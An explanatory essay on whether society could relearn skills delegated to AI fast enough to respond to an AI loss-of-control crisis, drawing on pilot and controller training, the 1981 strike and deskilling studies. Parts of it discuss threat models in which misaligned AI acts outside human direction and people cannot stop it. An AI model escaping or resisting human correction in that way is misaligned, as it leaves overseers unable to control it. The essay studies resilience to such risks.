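# Can people relearn delegated skills fast enough in an AI loss-of-control crisis?

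## What is the reversibility argument, and why does time matter to it?

People and organisations hand a growing share of skilled work to artificial intelligence (AI), from writing software to drafting legal documents. Those who used to do the work practise it less, and newcomers may never learn it. Some people worry that society could not take the work back if its AI systems failed or began to act against it. The reversibility argument, a reply to this worry, is that delegating work to AI is not a lasting danger because people could relearn and resume the work.

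The reversibility argument is that people can relearn the skills they delegate, just as someone who relies on a calculator can relearn long division. Even if this is true of almost every skill, relearning takes time, and a crisis may not leave people enough of it to finish before the damage is done.

### The argument in steps

No well-known work seems to state the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from the strongest premises a defender could reasonably claim.

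1. People did the delegated work before AI did, so the work lies within human ability.
2. The knowledge survives in textbooks, manuals, recordings and the memories of former practitioners.
3. Delegation therefore costs people their practice, which they can regain, and leaves their capacity to learn intact.
4. If AI systems became harmful or unreliable, people would notice and would want the work back.
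5. Urgent need speeds learning. Governments pay for training, institutions drop slow procedures, and students work harder than they would in ordinary times.
6. So people could take the work back before the harm became permanent.
7. So delegation is not a lasting danger.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute for most of the work that people delegate today. Step 1 has exceptions because machines do some things that no person ever did unaided, such as adjusting a fast industrial process many times a second. The fallback for those tasks is an older machine or a slower process rather than relearning a skill.

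The weak point is the move to step 6. Steps 4 and 5 give reasons to think that relearning would start and would go faster than usual, but neither gives a length of time. If a skill normally takes four years to acquire and an emergency cuts that to one, step 5 is true, but a month-long crisis would still end about eleven months before people had relearned the skill.

### Who holds something like it

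The closest published argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that people will stay in charge throughout, using methods engineers already know: audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. For catastrophic risks, they recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

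Narayanan and Kapoor argue for never losing control in the first place, and relearning lost work plays no real part in their argument. But they share the reversibility argument's confidence that there will be room to correct mistakes with AI, and that confidence depends on how fast AI advances and spreads. They reject scenarios of "fast takeoff", in which AI capabilities leap ahead within a short period, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They also grant that regulation would be harder if adoption were so fast that regulators could only step in too late. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they write that institutions will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts". If AI takes decades to spread, several years of relearning is short, and their position is consistent. They disagree with people who fear an acute crisis mostly about whether events could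 move much faster than that.

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy Lee points out that people have always delegated work to others whose aims might differ from their own, and have learned to supervise them. He expects organisations to learn to supervise AI in the same way, by trial and error, and sees no slippery slope from delegation to an AI takeover. Programmers can roll back a harmful change to their code, and executives can review a plan before anyone carries it out.

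Lee argues that an AI system might design a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months or years, so a week or even a month of human review would add little delay. That seems right for factories, because construction comes after the review and people can change their minds while it is under way. A reader in the comments at Understanding AI objected that a bodyguard's client would not thank him for pausing to double-check while an enemy's AI acted without pausing. Someone replying in the thread agreed that physical combat is one of the harder cases, and predicted that machines would take over tactical decisions while generals kept the strategic ones.

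The same thread contains a good example of reversal working. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and the profession learned to check. Each error did small, local damage, and most lawyers still knew how to check a brief. Neither condition is guaranteed in a loss-of-control crisis.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who take catastrophic risk seriously, also accept part of the argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from permanent ones, and they agree that delegation alone does not make a loss of human influence permanent. People may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their view, the danger begins when these are no longer realistic ways to regain influence. That could happen if an option still exists formally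 but takes longer to use than events allow.

### Fast and slow losses of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot promptly correct or stop them, though definitions vary. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most authors mean control over the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues prefer to ask whether people can still set goals and reliably achieve them. On their reading, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. A town whose water supply depends on a broken AI system has lost control of something important, even if the system has no goals of its own.

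They also report a proposal by Stix and colleagues (2025) to sort cases of lost control by severity and persistence. A defender of the reversibility argument can concede that a loss of control might happen and might be severe, but denies that it would persist.

One possible cause is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, the system serves a person with bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research might show the true risk to be zero. The reversibility argument does not depend on how large that risk is, because it concerns what people could do if something went badly wrong. The cause matters mainly because it affects how quickly people notice and whether anything is working against their response.

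Losses of control could happen at very different speeds. In an acute crisis, such as an attack on computer networks or the failure of an automated system that hospitals and power grids depend on, the decisive events take hours to weeks. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over years as AI takes over economic, political and cultural work. The standard source on gradual disempowerment is a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences because the incentives that shape them no longer favour people. Eventually people would be unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and this could happen without any single event marking the change.

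The reversibility argument looks much stronger if people lose control gradually, at least in terms of time. A process that takes fifteen years leaves room for a four-year training course. But perhaps nobody will enrol, because gradual disempowerment has no obvious point at which people would decide to relearn. Each year's delegation looks sensible, and the harms appear later. By the time people want the work back, they may also have less power to insist on it. In an acute crisis, the need is obvious within days, but people may have only days to relearn.

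### Possible, affordable, and finished in time

People who say that society "could always relearn" a skill may mean that some course of training would restore it, that society would provide the money and teachers and accept the lost work, or that people could finish relearning it in time. The reversibility argument depends on the third meaning, but the evidence people offer for it usually supports only the first two.

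Two durations make the difference clear. Relearning time runs from the decision to restore a skill until enough people can use it safely without AI. Response lag runs from the start of a crisis to an effective response, and covers everything in between. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and count too little reaction time among the ways in which people lose it. Response lag is the time for one full pass around such a loop. If the response needs a skill that nobody currently has, and each stage waits for the one before, then:

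response lag = time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + relearning time + time to act

Attributing a problem means working out that an AI system is causing it, and which one. Institutions can overlap some of these stages, for instance by starting training as a precaution before they know the cause. But unless training began before the crisis, the response lag is at least as long as the relearning time for any skill the response requires.

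Relearning is possible if it takes a finite amount of time, and acceptable if people are willing to do what it requires. It is in time only if the total response lag, including relearning, stays below the critical lag, which is the longest lag that still stops the damage before it passes a chosen limit. Relearning can meet the first two conditions and still come too late, because neither limits the total lag.

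In an invented example, an AI system has read every scan at a hospital for ten years, and the doctors no longer read scans unaided. One day the system starts marking some brain bleeds as normal. The staff take four days to notice, two more to rule out the scanners and identify the software as the cause, and one more to decide to switch it off. Doctors then need six months of supervised practice before they can safely read emergency head scans. The response lag is about 187 days, and relearning accounts for 180 of them.

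The doctors here could relearn to read scans, since the textbooks are still available and some of the older doctors did this work for years. A large hospital could easily afford six months' pay for a dozen doctors. But a patient with a bleeding brain may have only hours. Doubling the speed of the training would cut the lag to 97 days, which still wouldn't help anyone who arrives in the first three months.

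A real hospital would cope better than this, because it would send urgent scans to another hospital whose doctors still read them, or hire people who do. Reversal normally works this way, which probably explains much of the argument's intuitive appeal. A firm that drops a failed software product hires people who can do the old job, since the skill is still common, rather than waiting for its own staff to relearn it. Hospitals lose that option if most of them have delegated the same work to the same few systems. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that institutions which share models and infrastructure may fail together. So the ease with which one organisation reverses course today is weak evidence of how quickly a whole society could do it.

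Even the claim that relearning is possible needs qualifying, because Step 2 of the argument relies on recorded knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what organisations know is tacit, which means that nobody has written it down. They also cite electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, the productivity statistics showed little benefit from electric dynamos, because factories first had to change their layouts, their organisation of work and their training. Narayanan and Kapoor offer both points as reasons to expect AI to take over work gradually, but they are also reasons to expect that people would take work back gradually. Taking work back may be faster, since people have already made the change in the other direction and some of them remember the old arrangement, but a factory that had rebuilt itself around electric motors could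 not have gone back to steam in a week.

Organisations may not plan for this. In *AI Debris*, a study of what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, Frimpong (2026) argues that managers often expect human capabilities to return by themselves. He thinks they are likely to find too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge, less confidence in human judgement, and procedures still designed around the absent system. The mechanism is plausible, but his two cases do little to establish it. One is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, where he concedes that any lasting effect on recruiters is an inference. The other is a Dutch algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, used from 2013 to 2019, which contributed to false accusations against about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This shows how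 slowly an institution can repair harm after retiring a system, but not how slowly officials regain a skill. Direct studies of skill loss in pilots, doctors and others provide better evidence on that question.

### Which skills matter

So far, "the skill" has meant any skill people delegated. In a crisis, they would need some of these skills much sooner than others, and they could do without many of them for a long time.

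The most urgent skills are those needed to stop the AI. In the hospital, someone has to know how to disconnect the scan-reading system, how to confirm that it is off, and what else will stop working without it. Elsewhere the work might include isolating a network, revoking a system's access to accounts, or shutting down a data centre. Relatively few people need these skills, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work of controlling AI to grow, which would keep some of them in practice. But supervising a machine is different from doing its job, and an engineer who is excellent at shutting down the scan-reader may not know what a brain bleed looks like.

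People also need the skills to keep each other alive without the AI. The hospital's doctors must read emergency scans, while most routine ones can wait. For a country, the list would include running the grid and the water supply at some reduced level, moving food and treating the sick. Chin and colleagues illustrate how control can fail at this point with the example of a farmer who cannot cook and goes hungry even after a great harvest. If people lack these survival skills, they may hesitate to switch off a dangerous system, and that hesitation lengthens the response lag.

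The rest are the skills needed to restore normal output, such as reading every routine scan at the old speed or rebuilding the software that AI used to maintain. These skills require by far the most people and training. The reversibility argument is also most convincing here, because a society that can feed itself and maintain its electricity supply can take years to relearn them.

Both sides can go wrong by failing to distinguish these groups of skills. A critic who cites the full training of a specialist doctor as the time needed to respond to a crisis has probably picked the wrong skill, since shutting down an AI system doesn't require a radiologist. A defender who says that shutting it down takes minutes has dealt only with the first and smallest group of skills. In the comments under another article at Understanding AI, one sceptic about AI takeover accepts that people would be in trouble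 if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. The answer proposed there is not to give AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure. In practice, people would then keep doing the most urgent work themselves and wouldn't have to relearn it in a hurry.

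## How long does it take to train a pilot, a physician, an engineer or a grid operator?

Training a beginner for the jobs a country would most need in a crisis usually takes one to eleven years, including instruction, supervised practice and licensing. That is a reasonable first estimate of how long relearning would take, though probably too high for people who once did the job and have only lost practice. If a society delegated the job a generation ago, few such people remain, so the society would have to train mostly beginners.

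### Current training times

US federal regulations (eCFR) require 1,500 hours of flight time for an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest American pilot qualification. Current and former military pilots can apply with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000 or 1,250. A beginner would need about two years to log 1,500 hours at fifteen hours a week, and nearly three years at ten.

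*FCL.505.A ATPL(A)*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) licensing rules, requires the same total flight hours for the full European airline licence. Pilots must fly 500 of those hours in operations with more than one pilot, and they must already hold a lesser professional licence. RotatePilot's *Airline Transport Pilot License (ATPL)*, an unofficial guide for student pilots, estimates five to eight years from the first lesson to the full licence. But pilots start useful work long before that. Bentley (2021) explains in *Considerations Part FCL Appendix 3* that one continuous course can prepare a complete beginner to co-pilot an airliner.

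Grid operators have no equivalent of the 1,500 flight hours required of airline pilots. *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires certified operators in the control-room jobs that direct the high-voltage grid in real time. Candidates take one of four exams and must then complete continuing education every three years. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* also requires the organisations that run the grid to train their operators systematically. An exam can test knowledge of how power systems behave in general, but a new operator also has to learn a particular network, usually by working beside someone who already knows it.

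The table sets these jobs next to four others. Figures marked "US practice" are rounded, and they vary by state, employer and specialty.

| Job | Entry requirement | Minimum time | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot, US | Lesser pilot certificates | 1,500 flight hours, or 750 to 1,250 for some military pilots and aviation graduates | 2 to 3 years of steady flying | eCFR; usual time by arithmetic |
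| Airline pilot with full licence, Europe | Commercial or multi-crew licence | 1,500 flight hours | 5 to 8 years from first lesson | EASA; RotatePilot |
| Military pilot, US | Usually a degree and officer training | About 1 year of basic flying training | About 2 years to a first operational unit | US practice |
| Physician, US | Bachelor's degree | 4 years of medical school and 3 of residency (supervised hospital work) | 7 to 11 years after the degree | US practice |
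| Licensed engineer, US | Engineering degree | About 4 years of supervised work and two exams | About 8 years including the degree | US practice |
| Grid operator, North America | Set by the employer | An exam and the employer's training programme | Roughly 1 to 2 years | NERC for the exam; time from US practice |
| Reactor operator, US | Usually some power-plant experience | 1 to 2 years of training for one plant, then a federal exam | 3 years or more including the earlier experience | US practice |

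All of these times are longer than an acute crisis lasting hours to weeks. Even a pilot who flew eight hours every day would need just over six months to log 1,500 hours. But these are times to full qualification, and a crisis might require only part of a job. Someone who will only fly one type of aircraft in good weather, or read one kind of scan, has much less to learn.

### What fills the time

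Pilots spend most of their 1,500 flight hours in real aircraft, at first with an instructor and later often in paid work. At most 100 of the hours can come from simulators. Classroom study takes much less time. Before the written test for the airline certificate, applicants for the usual multi-engine rating take a course with at least 30 hours of classroom instruction and 10 in a simulator. Those minimums equal less than 3% of the flight time, though applicants have also had teaching for earlier certificates. A better textbook or an AI tutor would therefore mainly shorten a part of the training that is already short.

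Air traffic control shows what supervised practice involves. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) collects research by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how it trained American air traffic controllers in the 1980s. After a course at the FAA's academy, recruits assigned to centres that handle aircraft between airports memorised the maps of an area of airspace, then learned three jobs in turn: assistant, radar associate and radar controller. Each job required classroom work, simulated traffic and supervised practice with real aircraft, and recruits had to qualify for it on every sector, or block of airspace, in their area. The training took about three years on average, and some people needed six or more.

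Some of that time goes to learning itself, which takes repetition and experience of enough different situations, including rare ones. Local knowledge seems especially hard to teach quickly. A fully qualified controller who moved to another airport facility had to repeat all the relevant phases of training because the airspace was different. Even under an emergency decree, staff would need time to learn the layout of a city's approach routes or the weak points of a regional grid.

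Safety precautions also lengthen training. A trainee doctor works under someone who can step in, which takes up an expert's time and limits how many patients the trainee sees. Regulators could let trainees work alone sooner. This would lead to more mistakes, but it might be right in a severe shortage, when patients may otherwise have no doctor. In some jobs a mistake can affect many people, as when a grid operator turns a local fault into a regional blackout.

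A government could drop the rest fairly quickly because it consists of rules and paperwork. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* proposed making airline co-pilots hold the full airline certificate, which the agency had not previously required. In an emergency, a government could presumably return to the older standard overnight. The FAA has also made hiring faster. In 1988 it took an average of 18 months to hire a new controller, mostly because of background and medical checks. It redesigned the process and cut this to about six weeks.

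Air traffic control gives a rough measure of how much training time was due to rules. *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that controllers had needed four to five years to qualify fully before 1981. The government then waived the minimum time they had to spend in each pay grade. GAO estimated that they could now qualify in about half the time, but the average was about three years. The reversibility argument is therefore right that urgency speeds up training, and wartime governments went further. But controllers still needed years to qualify after the waiver, because it didn't shorten the learning itself.

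### Why instructors set the pace

The length of a course determines when the first people graduate, but the number who can qualify each year depends on whichever runs out first: instructors, simulators or supervised training places. A country that doubles its instructors but not its simulators may get no more graduates.

Suppose a country needs to train 20,000 people and has 1,000 instructors, who can each train four people a year. The course lasts one year and everyone passes. If no graduates become instructors, the country trains 4,000 people a year and takes five years to train all 20,000.

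Now suppose that one graduate in ten stays on to teach. The first class produces 4,000 graduates, of whom 400 become instructors. In the second year 1,400 instructors train 5,600 people, and in the third 1,960 train 7,840. That makes 17,440 graduates after three years, and the fourth class takes the total to 28,416. In general, if a share s of each class becomes instructors, then:

graduates after n years = 1,000 × ((1 + 4s)ⁿ − 1) / s

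This is compound growth, so raising s helps a lot if there is time for several rounds of training, which depends on the length of the course. With a three-year course, the first new instructors arrive only after three years, and their own first students qualify three years after that. The next table shows when the total reaches 20,000, counting graduates who stay on to teach. The figures for the three-year course are based on the generous assumption that each instructor can start four new students every year while still teaching the earlier ones.

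| Share of graduates who teach | One-year course | Three-year course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 7 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 6 years |

Even with the best planning, the country needs at least two years with the one-year course and at least six with the three-year course. With the one-year course, its best policy is to turn the whole first class into instructors, which gives it 5,000 instructors and a second class of exactly 20,000. With the three-year course, the original 1,000 instructors can produce only 12,000 graduates by the end of the fifth year.

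Training enough people takes longer when some students fail. If half the students on the one-year course fail, and one in ten graduates teaches, the country has 19,860 graduates after six years, still just short of the number it needs.

The example also leaves out a serious problem in a crisis, which is that the people who can teach a job are usually the same people who can do it. If only 1,000 people in the country can still read a brain scan unaided, they will read fewer scans while they are teaching. But if they all spend their time reading scans, nobody new will be ready to join them next year.

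### Air traffic control after 1981

The United States had to make this choice when it lost most of its air traffic controllers in a week. They went on strike on 3 August 1981, and two days later President Ronald Reagan fired those who had not returned. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Air Traffic Control System*, put the walkout at about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers. The papers that Broach collected give figures of 10,438 strikers and 4,669 remaining operational controllers. By GAO's figures, the number of fully qualified controllers dropped from 13,200 to about 3,400.

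Airliners kept flying during the strike. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of it, reports that 2,000 controllers who had not joined worked alongside about 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers. Aviation Week (1981) reported that the FAA expected 800 to 900 of the military controllers to be at work within two weeks. The FAA also cut air traffic by about a fifth and redrew the airspace between airports into 558 sectors, down from 721. Having fewer sectors reduced the number of controllers it needed but gave each one a larger area to watch. The NTSB investigated in August and September and found that the system could handle between 75% and 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike.

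The early safety record was good. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a statistical study of reported errors up to July 1982, found fewer controller errors per operation after the strike than before it. Lighter traffic and experienced staff probably helped.

Rebuilding the workforce was much slower. The academy had taken in about 13,400 candidates by November 1985, but only about half of the recruits passed both the academy and the training that followed. The FAA had reached its target of about 12,500 controllers by then, but only about 8,300 were fully qualified. At the 74 large facilities GAO studied, the number of fully qualified controllers was still only 4,700, down from 8,200. Smaller facilities had evidently recovered faster, which left the worst shortage at the large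 facilities, where the work was hardest.

A shortage of available instructors was a large part of the problem. The FAA's facilities received 3,416 trainees in 1982, compared with 701 in 1980. That May the FAA waived the usual course for instructors at facilities that were short of resources. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-82-146 through -149* (1982) reports that some controllers qualified on a position in the morning and were teaching it to someone else that afternoon. One trainee taught another for part of a shift, and then they swapped roles at a different position. At many facilities controllers were teaching for five to seven hours a shift, which the board considered very stressful for them and bad for learning. The board urged the FAA to cancel the waiver immediately.

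The shortage of good teaching persisted. GAO's 1986 report quotes a controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months, was already training a second student and felt unfit to do it. GAO (1987) found that some facilities could not provide enough qualified instructors, even with overtime. Because instructors and simulation laboratories were scarce, the large intake of 1981 to 1983 took several years to train.

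Later recruits did better. About 63% to 66% of those who left the academy for the larger centres in 1982 to 1984 qualified fully, compared with 80% to 83% of those who left in 1989 to 1991. More attention from instructors is a plausible reason, but the FAA had also changed its courses and how it selected recruits, and its researchers could not separate the causes.

Meanwhile, traffic recovered to 7% above its 1981 level, with the 74 large facilities handling over 28 million take-offs, landings and other operations in the first half of 1985, compared with the same months of 1981. Overtime across the system rose from about 377,000 hours in 1980 to 908,000 in 1985. The independent Flight Safety Foundation reported in January 1982 that the system was as safe as before the strike, but it no longer thought so when it reviewed GAO's findings four years later. GAO recommended limiting traffic again.

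In surveys for GAO's 1989 report *Aviation Safety*, most controllers also thought that trainees were not being adequately prepared for bad weather, emergencies and the use of backup systems. A workforce that seems complete in normal conditions can still lack the skills it would need in a crisis.

The exact end of the recovery is hard to date. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) counted 10,800 fully qualified controllers in September 1990, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put the FAA about 700 controllers short of its staffing goal of 18,300 that October, and some of the busiest facilities were further from their own goals. The FAA's researchers date the end of the recovery to mid-1992, nearly eleven years after the strike.

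Rebuilding the controller workforce could have taken less than eleven years. The FAA thought it had employed too many controllers before the strike and never intended to replace them all. It might also have tried harder if the airports had closed, but most flights were running, so it was under less pressure. Still, the FAA could recruit from the whole country, had a working academy, and gave its aptitude test more than 400,000 times between 1981 and 1992. After four years, it had only 63% as many fully qualified controllers as before the strike.

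The FAA restored service within weeks because it could call on several thousand people who already knew the work, and because passengers could put up with fewer flights. Hardly anyone had to relearn the job first. If an AI system had been directing the aircraft for twenty years, and the supervisors and the military had relied on it too, the FAA would have had to depend on training new controllers, which is slow, with almost no one to teach the first class. The strike is therefore good evidence that a country can get through the sudden loss of most of a skilled workforce when a minority are still in practice, but it gives little reason to think a country could manage without them.

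The air traffic controllers Reagan had dismissed could have restored the skill fastest. About 500 of them won their jobs back on appeal by early 1985. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that they took an average of four months to requalify by their own account, or six by their managers', while new recruits were taking about three years. These averages may be somewhat low, because the managers' figure leaves out 19 people who never requalified. On the other hand, one man who took nine months said that only about a month of it was on-the-job training, and he blamed a badly organised programme for the rest.

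Over 90% of the dismissed controllers whom GAO surveyed wanted to return. But about 60% of the existing workforce opposed taking any of them back, mainly because of the likely effect on morale, and the FAA's head opposed it too. The government did not open applications to them until September 1993, when the FAA no longer needed many controllers. More than 5,000 applications arrived in six weeks.

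## How quickly do skills fade, and is relearning faster than learning?

The dismissed air traffic controllers who won their jobs back requalified in a fraction of the time that new recruits needed, even after up to three and a half years away. If everyone who delegates work to AI could relearn it this quickly, relearning would take much less time than training a beginner. Whether they could depends on how much practice they have missed and whether they ever learned the work.

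### Skill decay and savings

Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Savings are the time people spare when they relearn a skill they once had, compared with learning it first. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, after experimenting on himself. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them perfectly, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again:

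savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables, he saved about 58% of the original learning time after twenty minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Most of the loss came within the first day, and forgetting was much slower after that.

By the same formula, the controllers' savings were 83% to 89%, because they requalified in four to six months instead of three years. Job skills probably last better than nonsense syllables because people practise them for years and each part of a skill helps them remember the rest. Knowledge from school can also last a long time. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school, some of them 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then hardly changed for up to 30.

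Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 studies of skills that people had stopped using. Performance barely changed within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, it had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average performer down to roughly the bottom 8% of a freshly trained group. It fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks requiring accuracy than on tasks requiring speed. Work delegated to AI is mostly mental and often has to be accurate, so the skills it requires may fade relatively quickly. But much of this research tested people who had only recently learned the skill, so it may overstate the loss for someone with twenty years' experience.

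In a crisis, people whose skills have decayed can do the work terribly on the first day and still recover within weeks if their savings are large enough. But even savings as large as the controllers' would not fit three years of training into an acute crisis. To requalify within two weeks, the controllers would have needed savings of about 99%.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have delegated most of their flying to automation for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on how well experts retain skills they seldom use. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' skills at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that are normally automated. Without a map display,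 some lost track of the aircraft's position, were unsure which navigation step came next, or failed to recognise a faulty instrument.

The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that supervising a machine can preserve some skill if the supervisor pays attention to what it does. But the study was small, and Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could compare one kind of skill with another but could not measure how far either had declined. Evidence on physical skill is also mixed. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann concluded that automation does erode fine control of the aircraft among pilots who get little manual practice.

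The COVID-19 pandemic grounded many pilots for months. When they returned, some told NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that they were rusty and had made mistakes they blamed on lack of recent flying. These reports are voluntary, so they don't measure how common the mistakes were, but they suggest that experts can notice their skills fading within a few months.

Pilots can quickly regain the minimum recent practice that American law requires. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and a pilot who hasn't can make them under supervision in an approved simulator. Airlines gave longer refresher courses to pilots who had been away longer. A few days or weeks of retraining is far less than the 1,500 flight hours a beginner needs, and some of it would fit within even an acute crisis. The reversibility argument works well for people like these pilots,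 who had years of experience and had missed only months of practice. The pilots also returned to airlines that still had simulators, instructors and colleagues who had never stopped flying.

### Skill loss under AI

The best-known study of experts who work with AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 Polish doctors who had begun to use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, explains that each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and that they had the AI on some days but not on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they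 did without it.

Losing a fifth of one's detection rate in three months would be alarmingly fast for an expert. But the doctors' patients or workload may also have changed between the two periods, and no comparison group went without AI throughout. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, therefore treats the result as grounds for a hypothesis and concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, wants more studies to confirm the result.

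*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

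Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary, because they were still using AI on other days during the period when they worked unassisted. That would make sense if the AI had changed how carefully they looked rather than what they knew. Earlier eye-tracking research found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance across the screen when AI is marking polyps for them. Doctors could presumably correct that habit much faster than they could learn to recognise an adenoma from scratch.

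The Norwegian results are still only mildly reassuring. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. Their results also do not rule out a drop of up to about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

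Randomised trials give clearer evidence of cause, though on simpler tasks and over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 online participants. One group worked through problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, where it gave the right answer to anyone who asked, while a control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

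| Task | People in the analysis | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second of the two fraction trials is more reliable. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. In the second, they fixed this by testing participants before the AI appeared. The gap between the groups in solving problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping them was no longer statistically significant.

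People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but participants who had used AI had missed about ten minutes of practice that the control group got, and they may also have become less willing to try. Their pay did not depend on solving the problems, so they had little reason to persist, whereas people in a crisis would have strong reasons to. In the second trial, the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This comparison is only suggestive because participants chose how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

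The AI company Anthropic tested how AI assistance affects learning a new skill. DevClass (2026) reports that the participants were 52 mainly junior software engineers who had used the Python programming language for more than a year. They completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. They fell furthest behind on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which would be particularly useful if an AI system had written the code.

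Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the trial supports the claim that access reduced learning in that setting. It does not establish which ways of using AI were harmful, because comparisons between styles of use are only descriptive, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out. The trial also did not measure skill loss, since none of the engineers knew Trio beforehand.

Accountants at one firm are a closer parallel to long-term delegation because they had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade, although it was not AI. Lenharo reports that when the firm took the system away, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

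All these studies show more about skill loss than about recovery, and most cover only a short period. None timed how long people took to regain their old performance. The Norwegian trial came closest, but the experienced doctors' final phase fell on average about four months after the phase with AI, so they could have lost some skill and recovered it unnoticed. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed students and staff at a German institute for six months, but they had no control group and say that six months was too short to reveal any reversal. The controllers of the 1980s are still better evidence about recovery after years without practice than anything from research on AI.

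### Could the loss be irreversible?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that recovery could be almost impossible. They claim that a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain the skill. If they were right, the reversibility argument would fail even without an acute crisis. Their equation for how skill changes over time is:

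dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

- H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and dH/dt is the speed at which it changes.
- D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1, so 1 − D is the share they still practise.
- α is the rate of learning.
- β is the rate of forgetting.
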